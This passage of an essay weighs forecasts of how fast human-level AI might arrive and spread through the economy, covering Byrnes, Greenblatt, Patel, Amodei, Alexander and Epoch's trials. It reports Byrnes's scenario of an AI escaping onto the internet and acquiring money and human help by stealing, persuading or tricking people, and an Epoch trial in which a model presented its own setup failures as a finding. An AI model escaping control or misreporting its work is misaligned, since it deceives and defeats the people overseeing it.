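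He doesn't think language models use that method, because they depend so much on imitation. Deaf children in Nicaragua who grew up without a grammatical language created one among themselves, but he argues that a language model trained on no grammatical text would not create one.

Developers now also use a lot of reinforcement learning. In *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026), Byrnes argues that it adds much less than imitation does. In his made-up example, a model that writes at random has one chance in 10^100 of solving a problem. Imitation raises that to one in a thousand, and reinforcement learning then raises it to nine in ten. Imitation has therefore doubled the chance of success about 322 times, and reinforcement learning about ten times.

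Those last ten doublings turn a nearly useless model into a reliable one. So *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) could also be right that major gains in ability are now coming from more reinforcement learning. Byrnes's argument is about where most of the model's knowledge came from, not how far the newer training can go.

### The numbers

Byrnes presents all of these as guesses:

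| Quantity | Byrnes's guess |
|---|---|
| Hardware for human-level AI at human speed | About one consumer gaming chip |
| Research between seeming irrelevant and superintelligence | 0 to 30 person-years |
| Time between the same two points | 0 to 2 years |
| Wait before the new kind of AI arrives | Probably 5 to 25 years |

Byrnes's hardware guess also covers training, which he expects to take a thousandth of the computing power that companies were using for language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, so the new AI would need about 2 × 10^22. Ten H100s could do that in a little over three weeks if they were busy all the time, which roughly matches his estimate of a couple of weeks on about that many chips. One commenter in 2025 gave a price of $200,000 for 3 × 10^23 operations. At that rate, the training run would cost around $13,000.

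If Byrnes is right that one gaming chip could run an AI worker, there would be no shortage of chips. Assuming a gaming chip does a tenth of the work of an H100, the world's roughly 50 million H100 equivalents could run 500 million AI workers, three times as many as it would take to do half of all knowledge work around the clock. But Byrnes doesn't defend his hardware guess in the essay. The guess rests on his opinions about what the brain computes, and much of the rest of the scenario depends on it.

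### Thirty person-years

Fifteen researchers could do 30 person-years of work in two years, whereas in AI 2027, AI companies and their AIs do millions of person-years of research to make the same progress.

Byrnes's number is so small partly because he starts counting late. Language models are already so useful that a new kind of AI will get little attention until it can do something they can't. Reaching that point may take decades of work, which he doesn't include in the 30 person-years. But by then the system must already understand language and do original intellectual work, and he can't think of any obstacle to superintelligence that it wouldn't already have overcome.

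After that, improvement should be easy. Developers could give the AI more artificial neurons than a brain has, run it faster, or copy it and merge what the copies learn. If they got stuck, they could look for missing tricks in about 100,000 papers on how the brain works. Those papers would make much more sense once somebody understood the basic method.

Language models seem to be evidence against this, because years of work on algorithms have made them more efficient. Byrnes replied in a note added to the essay in July 2026. He thinks people exaggerate these improvements, and that the real ones came from language models' dependence on huge amounts of data and computing power. A brain-like learner wouldn't have the same dependence, so we could infer little about it from the growth rates that Davidson and Tadepalli use.

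### Fast progress without self-improvement

Byrnes uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's formula, in which the speed of progress equals the effort put into improving an AI divided by the difficulty of improving it. Davidson expects improvements to keep getting harder, so in his account AI must supply ever more effort. Byrnes expects them to be easy for a while, so he thinks ordinary human effort would be enough.

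If the fifteen researchers need the full 30 person-years, they finish in two years even without help from their AI. If the AI doubles their pace for the second half of the work, they finish six months sooner. Self-improvement speeds up an already fast process only a little, so the scenario works whether Davidson's *r* is above or below 1.

Byrnes also thinks the important change will already have happened by the time an AI is excellent at AI research. It would be good at research because it could figure things out in general, so it could also learn cryptography or restaurant management. The AI Davidson describes would still have to learn most of those jobs.

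### Why nobody would be using it

At the start of those two years, the fifteen researchers have a program that does well on a few small tests. Customers can already buy a language model that is better at nearly everything, so they have no reason to buy this one.

A year later the program is improving quickly. An engineer who spends a month turning it into a product gives up a month she could have spent making it much better. Because the program runs on a handful of chips, the team doesn't need revenue to pay for a data centre. The team may also want to study such a strange system before letting the public use it, or worry that an AI built like a brain could suffer. Byrnes thinks the next version might be superintelligent before the team has used the current one much for its own work. At the low end of his range, a single training run takes the program from unimpressive to superintelligent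 within a week.

This argument depends more on the program becoming useful late than on the period being short. ChatGPT reached about 100 million users in roughly two months, so two years is plenty of time for a useful AI to spread. The argument is weakest for work that language models do badly. A mediocre brain-like learner that could control a robot well enough to clean hotel rooms would have customers, even if it couldn't write a decent email. Byrnes allows that an early version might make money in robotics, which would at least give the public some warning.

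### The AlphaZero analogy

The program AlphaZero taught itself chess, starting with random moves and no human games to copy. Byrnes writes that getting such a program to the level of a skilled player takes a lot of work, but making it far better than any human takes very little more. A program that copies human players improves quickly until it reaches human level, whereas one that learns for itself has no particular reason to stop there.

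Greenblatt tested this with the published training record of AlphaGo Zero, a closely related program that plays Go. After about 15 hours of training it was roughly as good as the thousandth-best human player. After about 40 hours, or about 2.7 times as much training, it was better than the best.

But Greenblatt warns that progress within one training run can look misleadingly fast. He estimates that if developers chose the best program size for each amount of computing power, training a strongly superhuman player would take 30 to 300 times as much computing power as training a skilled one.

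Whether that is a small or a large amount depends on Byrnes's hardware guess. If the first human-level system trains on ten chips, 300 times as much is 3,000 chips, which a company could rent within weeks. If it needs the largest data centre in the world, the developers have to wait for more chips. At the recent growth rate of 3.3-fold a year, a 30-fold increase takes nearly three years and a 300-fold increase nearly five. Many firms could start using the human-level system in the meantime.

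The analogy, like Davidson's use of AlphaZero, is weaker for work unlike Go, as a commenter on Byrnes's 2026 essay objected. A brain-like AI could practise programming millions of times, but it couldn't practise running a restaurant that often.

### Could it arrive more gradually?

Greenblatt's main objection is that developers will build a worse version first. He expects it to need far more computing power than the efficient one, and thinks developers might combine it with language models. He expects someone with a much larger cluster to have trained a system that automates big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip. He gave about a 3% chance that a small team with fewer than 32 H100s would go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, ahead of any better-funded group. That scenario is much narrower than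 Byrnes's, which allows up to two years.

Byrnes doubts that adding imitation would help. If Alice hears Bob say something she doesn't understand, she asks him what he means. A part of her brain that made her repeat his words in similar situations would interfere with her learning. He accepts that being able to predict what Bob would say helps Alice. He expects researchers to address efficiency early, while they are still working on small demonstrations that nobody else cares about.

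Greenblatt replied that developers need only find some way to use human data, even if brains don't use it that way. The history of Go supports him. The first version of AlphaGo began by imitating human games, and it beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo Zero learned without human games and was stronger, but it came a year and a half later. If the new kind of AI follows the same pattern, people would first have a weaker version that also learned from human data, though perhaps not for long.

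Another commenter argued that because evolution works by small steps that each have to be useful, the brain's algorithm might consist of, say, twenty separate innovations. Researchers could find a few of them, build a mediocre AI, and spend years looking for the rest. Byrnes replied that such an AI would probably still be worse than a language model, so it wouldn't count as impressive. This protects his two-year estimate but makes it less surprising, because the years of slow progress would come before the two years begin. For diffusion, though, he may be counting from the right point, since firms don't adopt products that are worse than the ones they have.

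Language models could also gain the ability to learn on the job, which Byrnes thinks they lack. A commenter on *You can’t imitation-learn how to continual-learn* pointed to several promising results, including work by the company Sakana in February 2026 on updating a language model instantly from a document. If models gained this ability gradually, firms would see the change as a series of better products.

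### Language models since 2025

In 2025, Byrnes wrote that language models would never be able to found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. The measurements from 2026 don't test this, because they cover much shorter tasks.

He also expected language models to remain ordinary research aids, like search engines or programming tools. That now looks too pessimistic. If METR is right that AI caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, it has had a much larger effect than an ordinary tool would.

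Byrnes still holds his main view. In a July 2026 comment under his essay, he wrote that people can figure things out over long periods in a way that language models can't, "not now and not ever". He admitted that it is hard to predict from this what future models will fail to do. That makes his view difficult to test, because he could describe almost any new achievement as a different kind of figuring out.

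### The Riemann hypothesis

Some ideas are hard to find, even if they turn out to be simple. Byrnes made this point in reply to people who say that if a much better kind of AI were possible, somebody would have found it already. His example was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, which nobody had proved despite a $1 million prize.

On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had found a proof. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof consists of 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several proof checkers.

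This doesn't refute Byrnes, because he never predicted that language models would fail to prove the hypothesis. He used it as an example of an idea that people had missed. In one way the proof supports his argument, because it shows that a problem can be solved suddenly after mathematicians have failed for 167 years. The same could happen with the brain's learning algorithm.

However, the proof makes it harder to believe that language models will play only a minor part in finding that algorithm. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Mathematics suits AI because proofs are easy to check, but if Byrnes is right about hardware, a new learning algorithm would be fairly easy to check too, since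 a full training run would take a few weeks on ten chips. Language models could try thousands of ideas, and his estimate of 5 to 25 years might be too long. Byrnes has said he wouldn't much care if language models did find the algorithm, because he is worried about what happens afterwards.

It is less clear whether the proof shows that language models can go beyond what they learned from people. In July, writing mainly about an earlier result, Byrnes said that mathematicians with the right background could quickly understand AI-generated solutions using concepts they already had. He contrasted this with AlphaZero, which built its knowledge of chess from nothing. In *Happy, those able to know the causes of things*, the mathematician Guillen (2026) takes a similar view of mathematics from language models. He argues that mathematicians should take communal pride in it, and notes that one of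 September's results on fluid flow owed a lot to ideas from two human mathematicians.

Nobody has quickly understood the Riemann proof. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Mathematicians will have to work through the proof to find out whether it is so long because it contains unfamiliar ideas or because it combines familiar ones in millions of tedious steps. It also isn't yet an example of the kind of discovery that looks elegant in hindsight, which is what Byrnes hopes to illustrate. If the brain's learning method were as complicated as this proof, 30 person-years of research wouldn't achieve much.

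### No warning from adoption figures

In this scenario, we couldn't use surveys of AI use to predict when human-level AI will arrive. American workers might be using language models for 6% or 60% of their hours when the fifteen researchers have their breakthrough. METR's measurements wouldn't help either, because they track language models at large companies. The early signs would be in obscure research papers and small demonstrations, and Byrnes expects most people to ignore them.

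Alexander's diffusion gap could begin with almost no warning. If the developers kept control of the AI, regulators would have had no time to prepare for it, and firms would still have to decide who was responsible for its mistakes. But firms that had already reorganised around language models might use the new AI quickly. For example, an insurer whose claims system already accepts decisions from one kind of AI could connect another to it. How widely firms use AI now could therefore affect how fast the new AI spreads, even though it gives no warning that the AI is coming.

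Byrnes thinks it more likely that the AI would escape onto the internet and pursue its own goals. Firms' willingness to adopt it would then matter much less, because the AI would choose which work to do. One commenter objected that the AI would still depend on human power stations, factories and supply chains, which would take a long time to replace. Byrnes replied that it could earn or steal money, and could get people to do what it needed by hiring, persuading or tricking them.

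## How long the gap might be: Patel, Amodei and Alexander

Byrnes thinks a truly human-level AI could find its own way into the economy. In response to the claim that new technologies take a long time to spread, he points out that skilled, experienced and enterprising immigrants find work at once, and says such an AI could do whatever they do. Patel quotes this in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* and argues that firms make little use of AI today because the models can't do most jobs. He calls the talk of slow diffusion "cope", an excuse for what the models lack.

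If Patel is right, light use of AI in 2026 is very weak evidence of how long human-level AI will take to spread. If legal and organisational obstacles are the cause instead, many of them will still be there when human-level AI arrives.

### Easier than hiring a person

A new employee may need months to learn how a firm works. Patel expects a human-level AI to read all of the firm's messages and documents in minutes and to pick up whatever its other copies there have learned. Hiring people is also risky because an employer can't easily tell good candidates from bad ones, and a bad choice is expensive. A firm that liked one copy of an AI could start a hundred more. Since companies hire people all the time despite these difficulties, Patel thinks they would take on AI much more readily.

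Ordinary staff turnover could spread AI quickly, even if employers dismissed no one. Suppose a fifth of knowledge workers leave their jobs each year and employers fill every vacancy with AI. AI would do 20% of the jobs after one year, 36% after two and half after just over three. Alexander's diffusion gap would therefore close in about three years.

The comparison with immigrants works less well for the whole economy than for a single firm. The United States grants permanent residence to about a million people a year, whereas doing half of the world's knowledge work might take 167 million AI workers. Immigrants can also sign contracts, and a client can sue them. Even so, many don't find suitable work immediately. A skilled surgeon who moves to America usually has to repeat years of hospital training before she may operate. Byrnes's example therefore suits programming much better than medicine.

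### Two fast curves

Patel put his argument to Amodei in February 2026. Amodei replied that diffusion was real, but that some people used the word to dismiss AI. He described two fast exponential curves, one for what models can do and another, slightly later, for their spread through the economy. He expects AI to spread much faster than any earlier technology, but "not infinitely fast".

Amodei's example was Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. It is very easy to set up, and in principle a developer at a large company could start using it as soon as one at a start-up. In practice, he said, start-ups and keen individual developers adopt a new product many months before a large food company does. The large company's lawyers have to approve the product, and it has to pass security checks. The company's leaders have to decide that it is worth, say, $50 million, and then explain to managers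 two levels down how 3,000 developers will get it. Some large companies were so impressed that they took shortcuts in their usual purchasing process.

This is good evidence of friction, because the product and the job are the same in both kinds of company. But it is evidence of a delay of only months, and it comes from a man who sells the product and has a strong incentive to say that customers will adopt it soon.

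Amodei agreed with Patel that human-level AI had not arrived. He said "we would know it" if a data centre held what he calls a country of geniuses, meaning AI as capable as Nobel Prize winners that can also use a computer as people do. He had a hunch that such AI was one or two years away, and thought revenue in the trillions might follow a year or two later, or possibly as many as five. His estimate of the delay may be shorter than Alexander's partly because he starts counting from a more capable AI.

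Patel and Amodei mainly disagree about what today's models lack. Patel's video editors spend months learning what he and his audience like, and he can't teach a model in the same way. Amodei replied that a model could study the old episodes, read what viewers say about them and question the staff, once it could use a computer reliably enough. Programmers rarely complain that Claude is new to the company, he said, because it can read the existing code. Patel answered that few other jobs have a written record as complete as code.

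A firm could create such a record by writing down everything its staff know about their customers and methods. That would be a slow and expensive reorganisation, and an observer would probably call it friction. But an AI that learned from a few words of correction, as a person does, wouldn't need the record. Some of today's friction therefore comes from working around abilities the models lack, and it should shrink as they improve.

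### Anthropic's revenue

Patel also argued that because knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, firms would gladly spend trillions on an AI that could replace them. In December 2025 he put AI companies' revenue a factor of 10,000 below that level.

Amodei answered by citing Anthropic's revenue, which had risen about tenfold in each of the previous three years and by another few billion dollars in January 2026 alone. He guessed that growth would slow somewhat during the year.

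Anthropic published more recent figures in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing for its sale of shares to the public. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion, an annual rate of $68 billion.

| Period | Anthropic's revenue, as a yearly rate |
|---|---|
| End of 2023 | $100 million |
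| End of 2024 | $1 billion |
| End of 2025 | $9 billion to $10 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $68 billion |

Tenfold growth a year from $10 billion in January would have brought the rate to about $42 billion by the middle of the third quarter, so Anthropic was ahead of its old pace. The comparison is rough because Amodei gave round numbers and the filing covers a full quarter. Growth did slow in the third quarter, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

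If knowledge workers earn $30 trillion a year, their pay was about 3,000 times Anthropic's revenue alone at the end of 2025 and about 440 times by the third quarter of 2026. Patel's factor of 10,000 was too high when he wrote it and is now far out of date.

Even 440 is too high an estimate of how much AI still has to grow, because firms would expect to pay an AI less than a person. If AI did half of all knowledge work at a tenth of the human wage, it would earn $1.5 trillion a year, or 22 times Anthropic's current rate. Amodei thought revenue from powerful AI might still grow threefold to tenfold a year even at hundreds of billions of dollars. Starting from $68 billion, Anthropic alone would reach $1.5 trillion in just under three years at the slower rate and about 16 months at the faster one.

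We can't tell from fast growth whether the models' limited ability or friction had been holding customers back. Anthropic released better models throughout the year, so sales may have risen because the new models could do more or because firms had finally approved the old ones. Anthropic could help separate these effects by publishing how much existing customers spend on a model in the months after its release. If spending kept climbing while the model stayed the same, friction had probably been holding customers back.

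Patel predicted that AI companies would earn hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 without having automated all knowledge work, and that he would then conclude that something else was missing. Revenue may reach that level years early, but he could still be right about the missing abilities.

Anthropic's purchases show how unsure the company is about diffusion. Patel asked why a company that expected a country of geniuses so soon didn't buy as many chips as it could. Amodei explained that data centres take a year or two to build. He said that if Anthropic planned for another two years of tenfold growth, it would have to commit about $5 trillion, and it would go bankrupt if the growth came a year late. By November, according to Rijo, its commitments for computing power were $895.4 billion. That is 13 years of revenue at the current rate, but less than a fifth of the $5 trillion Amodei said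 tenfold growth would require.

### Users with nothing in their way

If legal and organisational obstacles explain most of the shortfall, people who don't face them should already get most of the benefit of AI. They can use any model they like without approval. If they still do most of their work themselves, the models probably lack something.

Patel is such a user. He runs his own podcast and has spent years trying to build AI tools for small jobs, such as choosing the best clips from a transcript. He told Amodei that the models did perhaps a seven-out-of-ten job and that he couldn't coach them to do better, so he still hired people.

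Anthropic has even fewer obstacles to using Claude, because it never had to wait for permission to use its own models. Amodei estimated that AI programming tools were speeding up the company's work by 15% to 20% in February 2026, compared with about 5% six months earlier. By October, METR thought Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of help from AI. These figures measure different things, but they suggest a steep rise in how much AI was helping the company. Better models are the most likely cause, although Anthropic's staff were also learning how to use them.

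Epoch AI has come closest to a proper test. The research group gave AI models tasks its staff regularly do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standard it expects of employees. The first round, in October, covered six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) write in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every one of those tasks if a person had submitted it.

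Some of the mistakes were basic errors of judgement. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about those models' abilities. Fable 5.1 drew a cluttered chart despite having plenty of examples of Epoch's style, while a human designer drew a simple one. The models generally did better at well-defined work, such as data analysis, than at open-ended work.

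Epoch repeated the trial in November with six newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so they would have made poor supervisors of one another.

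No regulator or union stood in Epoch's way, and its staff wanted to know whether AI could do their jobs. Their results support Patel's view, as does Epoch's use of AI for a task it had removed from the trial. Once Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart at the first try, Epoch soon started to partly automate that step in its daily work.

But Epoch tested whether AI could do a task alone, and AI can save a lot of time without passing that test. If a report takes a researcher ten hours, and she needs four to check and repair an AI's draft, she saves six, but she saves nothing if checking and repairing takes ten. A score of 82% could mean either, depending on how hard the remaining mistakes are to find. Eleven tasks at one research group also can't represent all office work, since other jobs, such as bookkeeping, may need less judgement than research.

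Even a model that passed would be unable to do some jobs. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) considers Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He adds that this standard excludes most actual jobs, because using a computer is only one part of them. An estate agent, for example, also has to show people round houses.

Friction still matters for people who aren't as free as Epoch's staff. One reader of Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's blog, works in something close to the public sector, where office computers block ordinary AI models and offer only a simple government chatbot. While working from home, the reader gave some public data to Claude on a personal laptop and saved about half an hour. The reader's colleagues could have used the same AI if their employer had allowed it. This example fits the differences in AI use between people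 in the same occupation, which better models alone wouldn't remove.

It seems that AI's missing abilities explain why even the users freest to adopt it keep most of their jobs, while friction explains much of the difference between those users and everyone else. Human-level AI would have the missing abilities, but the friction would probably last months in a software firm and years in a government office.

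### Alexander's estimates

In June 2026, Alexander gave a 25% chance that the diffusion gap would be shorter than three years and a 50% chance that it would be shorter than ten. He declined to give a 75% figure because he expects other changes to make the idea of diffusion obsolete by then.

He starts from the personal computer, which he says took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most of them. By almost every measure he considers, AI is so far ahead of the PC's pace. The firms that sell it, for instance, have increased their sales more quickly than computer makers had at the same stage. He therefore halves the figure to 10 years, partly to limit objections from experts who insist that diffusion is hard.

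The comparison may make ten years look too short, because a computer counts as in use at a job as soon as an employee has one on her desk, even though the PC never did half of all knowledge work.

His main reason to expect a shorter gap is that AI could manage its own adoption. A firm that wanted computers had to find an IT department, security experts and specialist software. A human-level AI could do all of that work itself. The day after a firm signed a contract, the AI could start connecting itself to the firm's systems and planning staff training. The directors would still have to decide to sign, and the firm would be wise to have someone else check the security of an AI that had set up its own access.

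Regulation is his main reason to expect a longer gap. It accounts for much of the probability he gives to gaps over three years and almost all of the probability he gives to gaps over ten. But he thinks regulation delayed even Waymo by only about five years. Many jobs need no government approval, and he expects AI's success in those jobs to provide the evidence needed to win approval in others. This would work better for accountancy than for surgery, since a good record with tax returns is weak evidence that an AI can perform an operation.

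Alexander also gives a 50% chance that AI will surpass the top human geniuses in 90% of fields less than four years after it reaches human level. In most of the futures he imagines, superhuman AI therefore exists before human-level AI has finished spreading. That is hard to reconcile with a ten-year median for diffusion, because he also says that once AI is superintelligent, its ability to arrange its own adoption matters most. The two estimates are consistent only if laws can hold back a superhuman AI for several years, or if being smarter than any genius doesn't help much with persuading institutions, such as hospital boards, to adopt it.

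### One chance in sixteen

Alexander gives a 25% chance that AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs will exist by 2027. If it does, and the gap is shorter than three years, AI will be doing half of knowledge work by the end of 2030. During an argument about a bet, a reader of Astral Codex Ten multiplied that 25% by the chance of a gap that short and got 1 in 16, or about 6%.

This is a minimum if the two events are independent, because it leaves out other ways to reach the same result. For example, the AI could arrive in 2028 and spread in two years, or arrive in early 2027 and take three and a half. Including all such cases, and distributing Alexander's probabilities evenly over the years between his stated dates, gives a rough total of 8%.

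The events are probably not independent, as another reader suspected. If AI arrives early because it has learned to improve itself, it may also be unusually good at arranging its own adoption. If that raised the chance of a gap under three years from 25% to 40%, the chance of both an early arrival and a short gap would be 25% of 40%, or 10%. But there would also be fewer chips to run an early AI on, and firms and regulators would have had less time to prepare. If that cut the chance of a short gap to 10%, the chance of both would be only 2.5%. Alexander's two figures alone allow the chance of both to be anywhere from zero to 25%, so 1 in 16 is not a minimum unless we assume independence.

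Readers also argued about what would count as AI doing half of knowledge work. One wanted to bet on a collapse in office employment, but others pointed out that jobs might not disappear. If AI did 90% of the work and total output grew tenfold, the remaining 10% would equal all the work people do today. Alexander's gap could therefore close while most people kept their jobs, so employment figures might not show it.

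### Why the medians don't add up

Alexander's median date for human-level AI is 2034, and his median gap is ten years. His median date for AI doing half of knowledge work is not necessarily 2044, because adding two medians does not usually give the median of the total.

For example, suppose two waits follow one another, and each is equally likely to last 1, 5 or 15 years. Each has a median of five years, but their total has a median of 16 years, the middle of the nine equally likely totals (2, 6, 6, 10, 16, 16, 20, 20 and 30). The median total is more than ten years because each wait could be much longer than five. Alexander's estimates also have long tails, since he leaves a 25% chance that human-level AI arrives after 2045. If the two waits were independent, his median for the whole process would probably be later than 2044.

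Yet the scenario he considers most likely is much earlier, with human-level AI arriving in 2031 and automating more than half of jobs by the late 2030s, a gap of roughly six to eight years. This is consistent with his medians, because when a forecast has a long tail of late dates, the most likely date comes before the median, just as the most common income in a country is lower than the median.

### Surveys of experts

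In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, AI researchers seemed to predict a far longer gap, with 69 years between machines that outperform people at every task and the full automation of labour. But Sarma and colleagues report a gap of 104 years in the previous year's survey, so the researchers can't have held very settled views about it.

AI Impacts told respondents to think about "feasibility, not adoption" for both milestones, so the survey didn't measure diffusion. One question concerned tasks and the other occupations, and different researchers answered them. An AI that could do every task should be able to do every occupation, so most of the 69-year gap probably reflects how people react to the two descriptions. Alexander's milestones are also much easier to reach, since they require half of knowledge work, while the survey's cover all labour, including plumbing and surgery.

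The predicted dates for sufficiently capable AI have moved much closer since then. Sarma and colleagues write that the central estimates from prediction markets, and from models that extrapolate from computing power, are now in the 2030s. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected wait for general AI has fallen from 50 years to about five, even for versions of the question that require robotics. None of these forecasts covers how long adoption would take afterwards.

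A survey of the gap would have to ask each expert for both dates, or directly for the time between them. Alexander did something like this when he invited his readers to submit their own version of every estimate in his post, including the diffusion gap. His readers chose to take part and had just read his answers, so they are a poor substitute for a panel of economists and AI researchers. Asking such a panel the same questions every year would show whether experts expect a shorter gap as they watch firms adopt better models.
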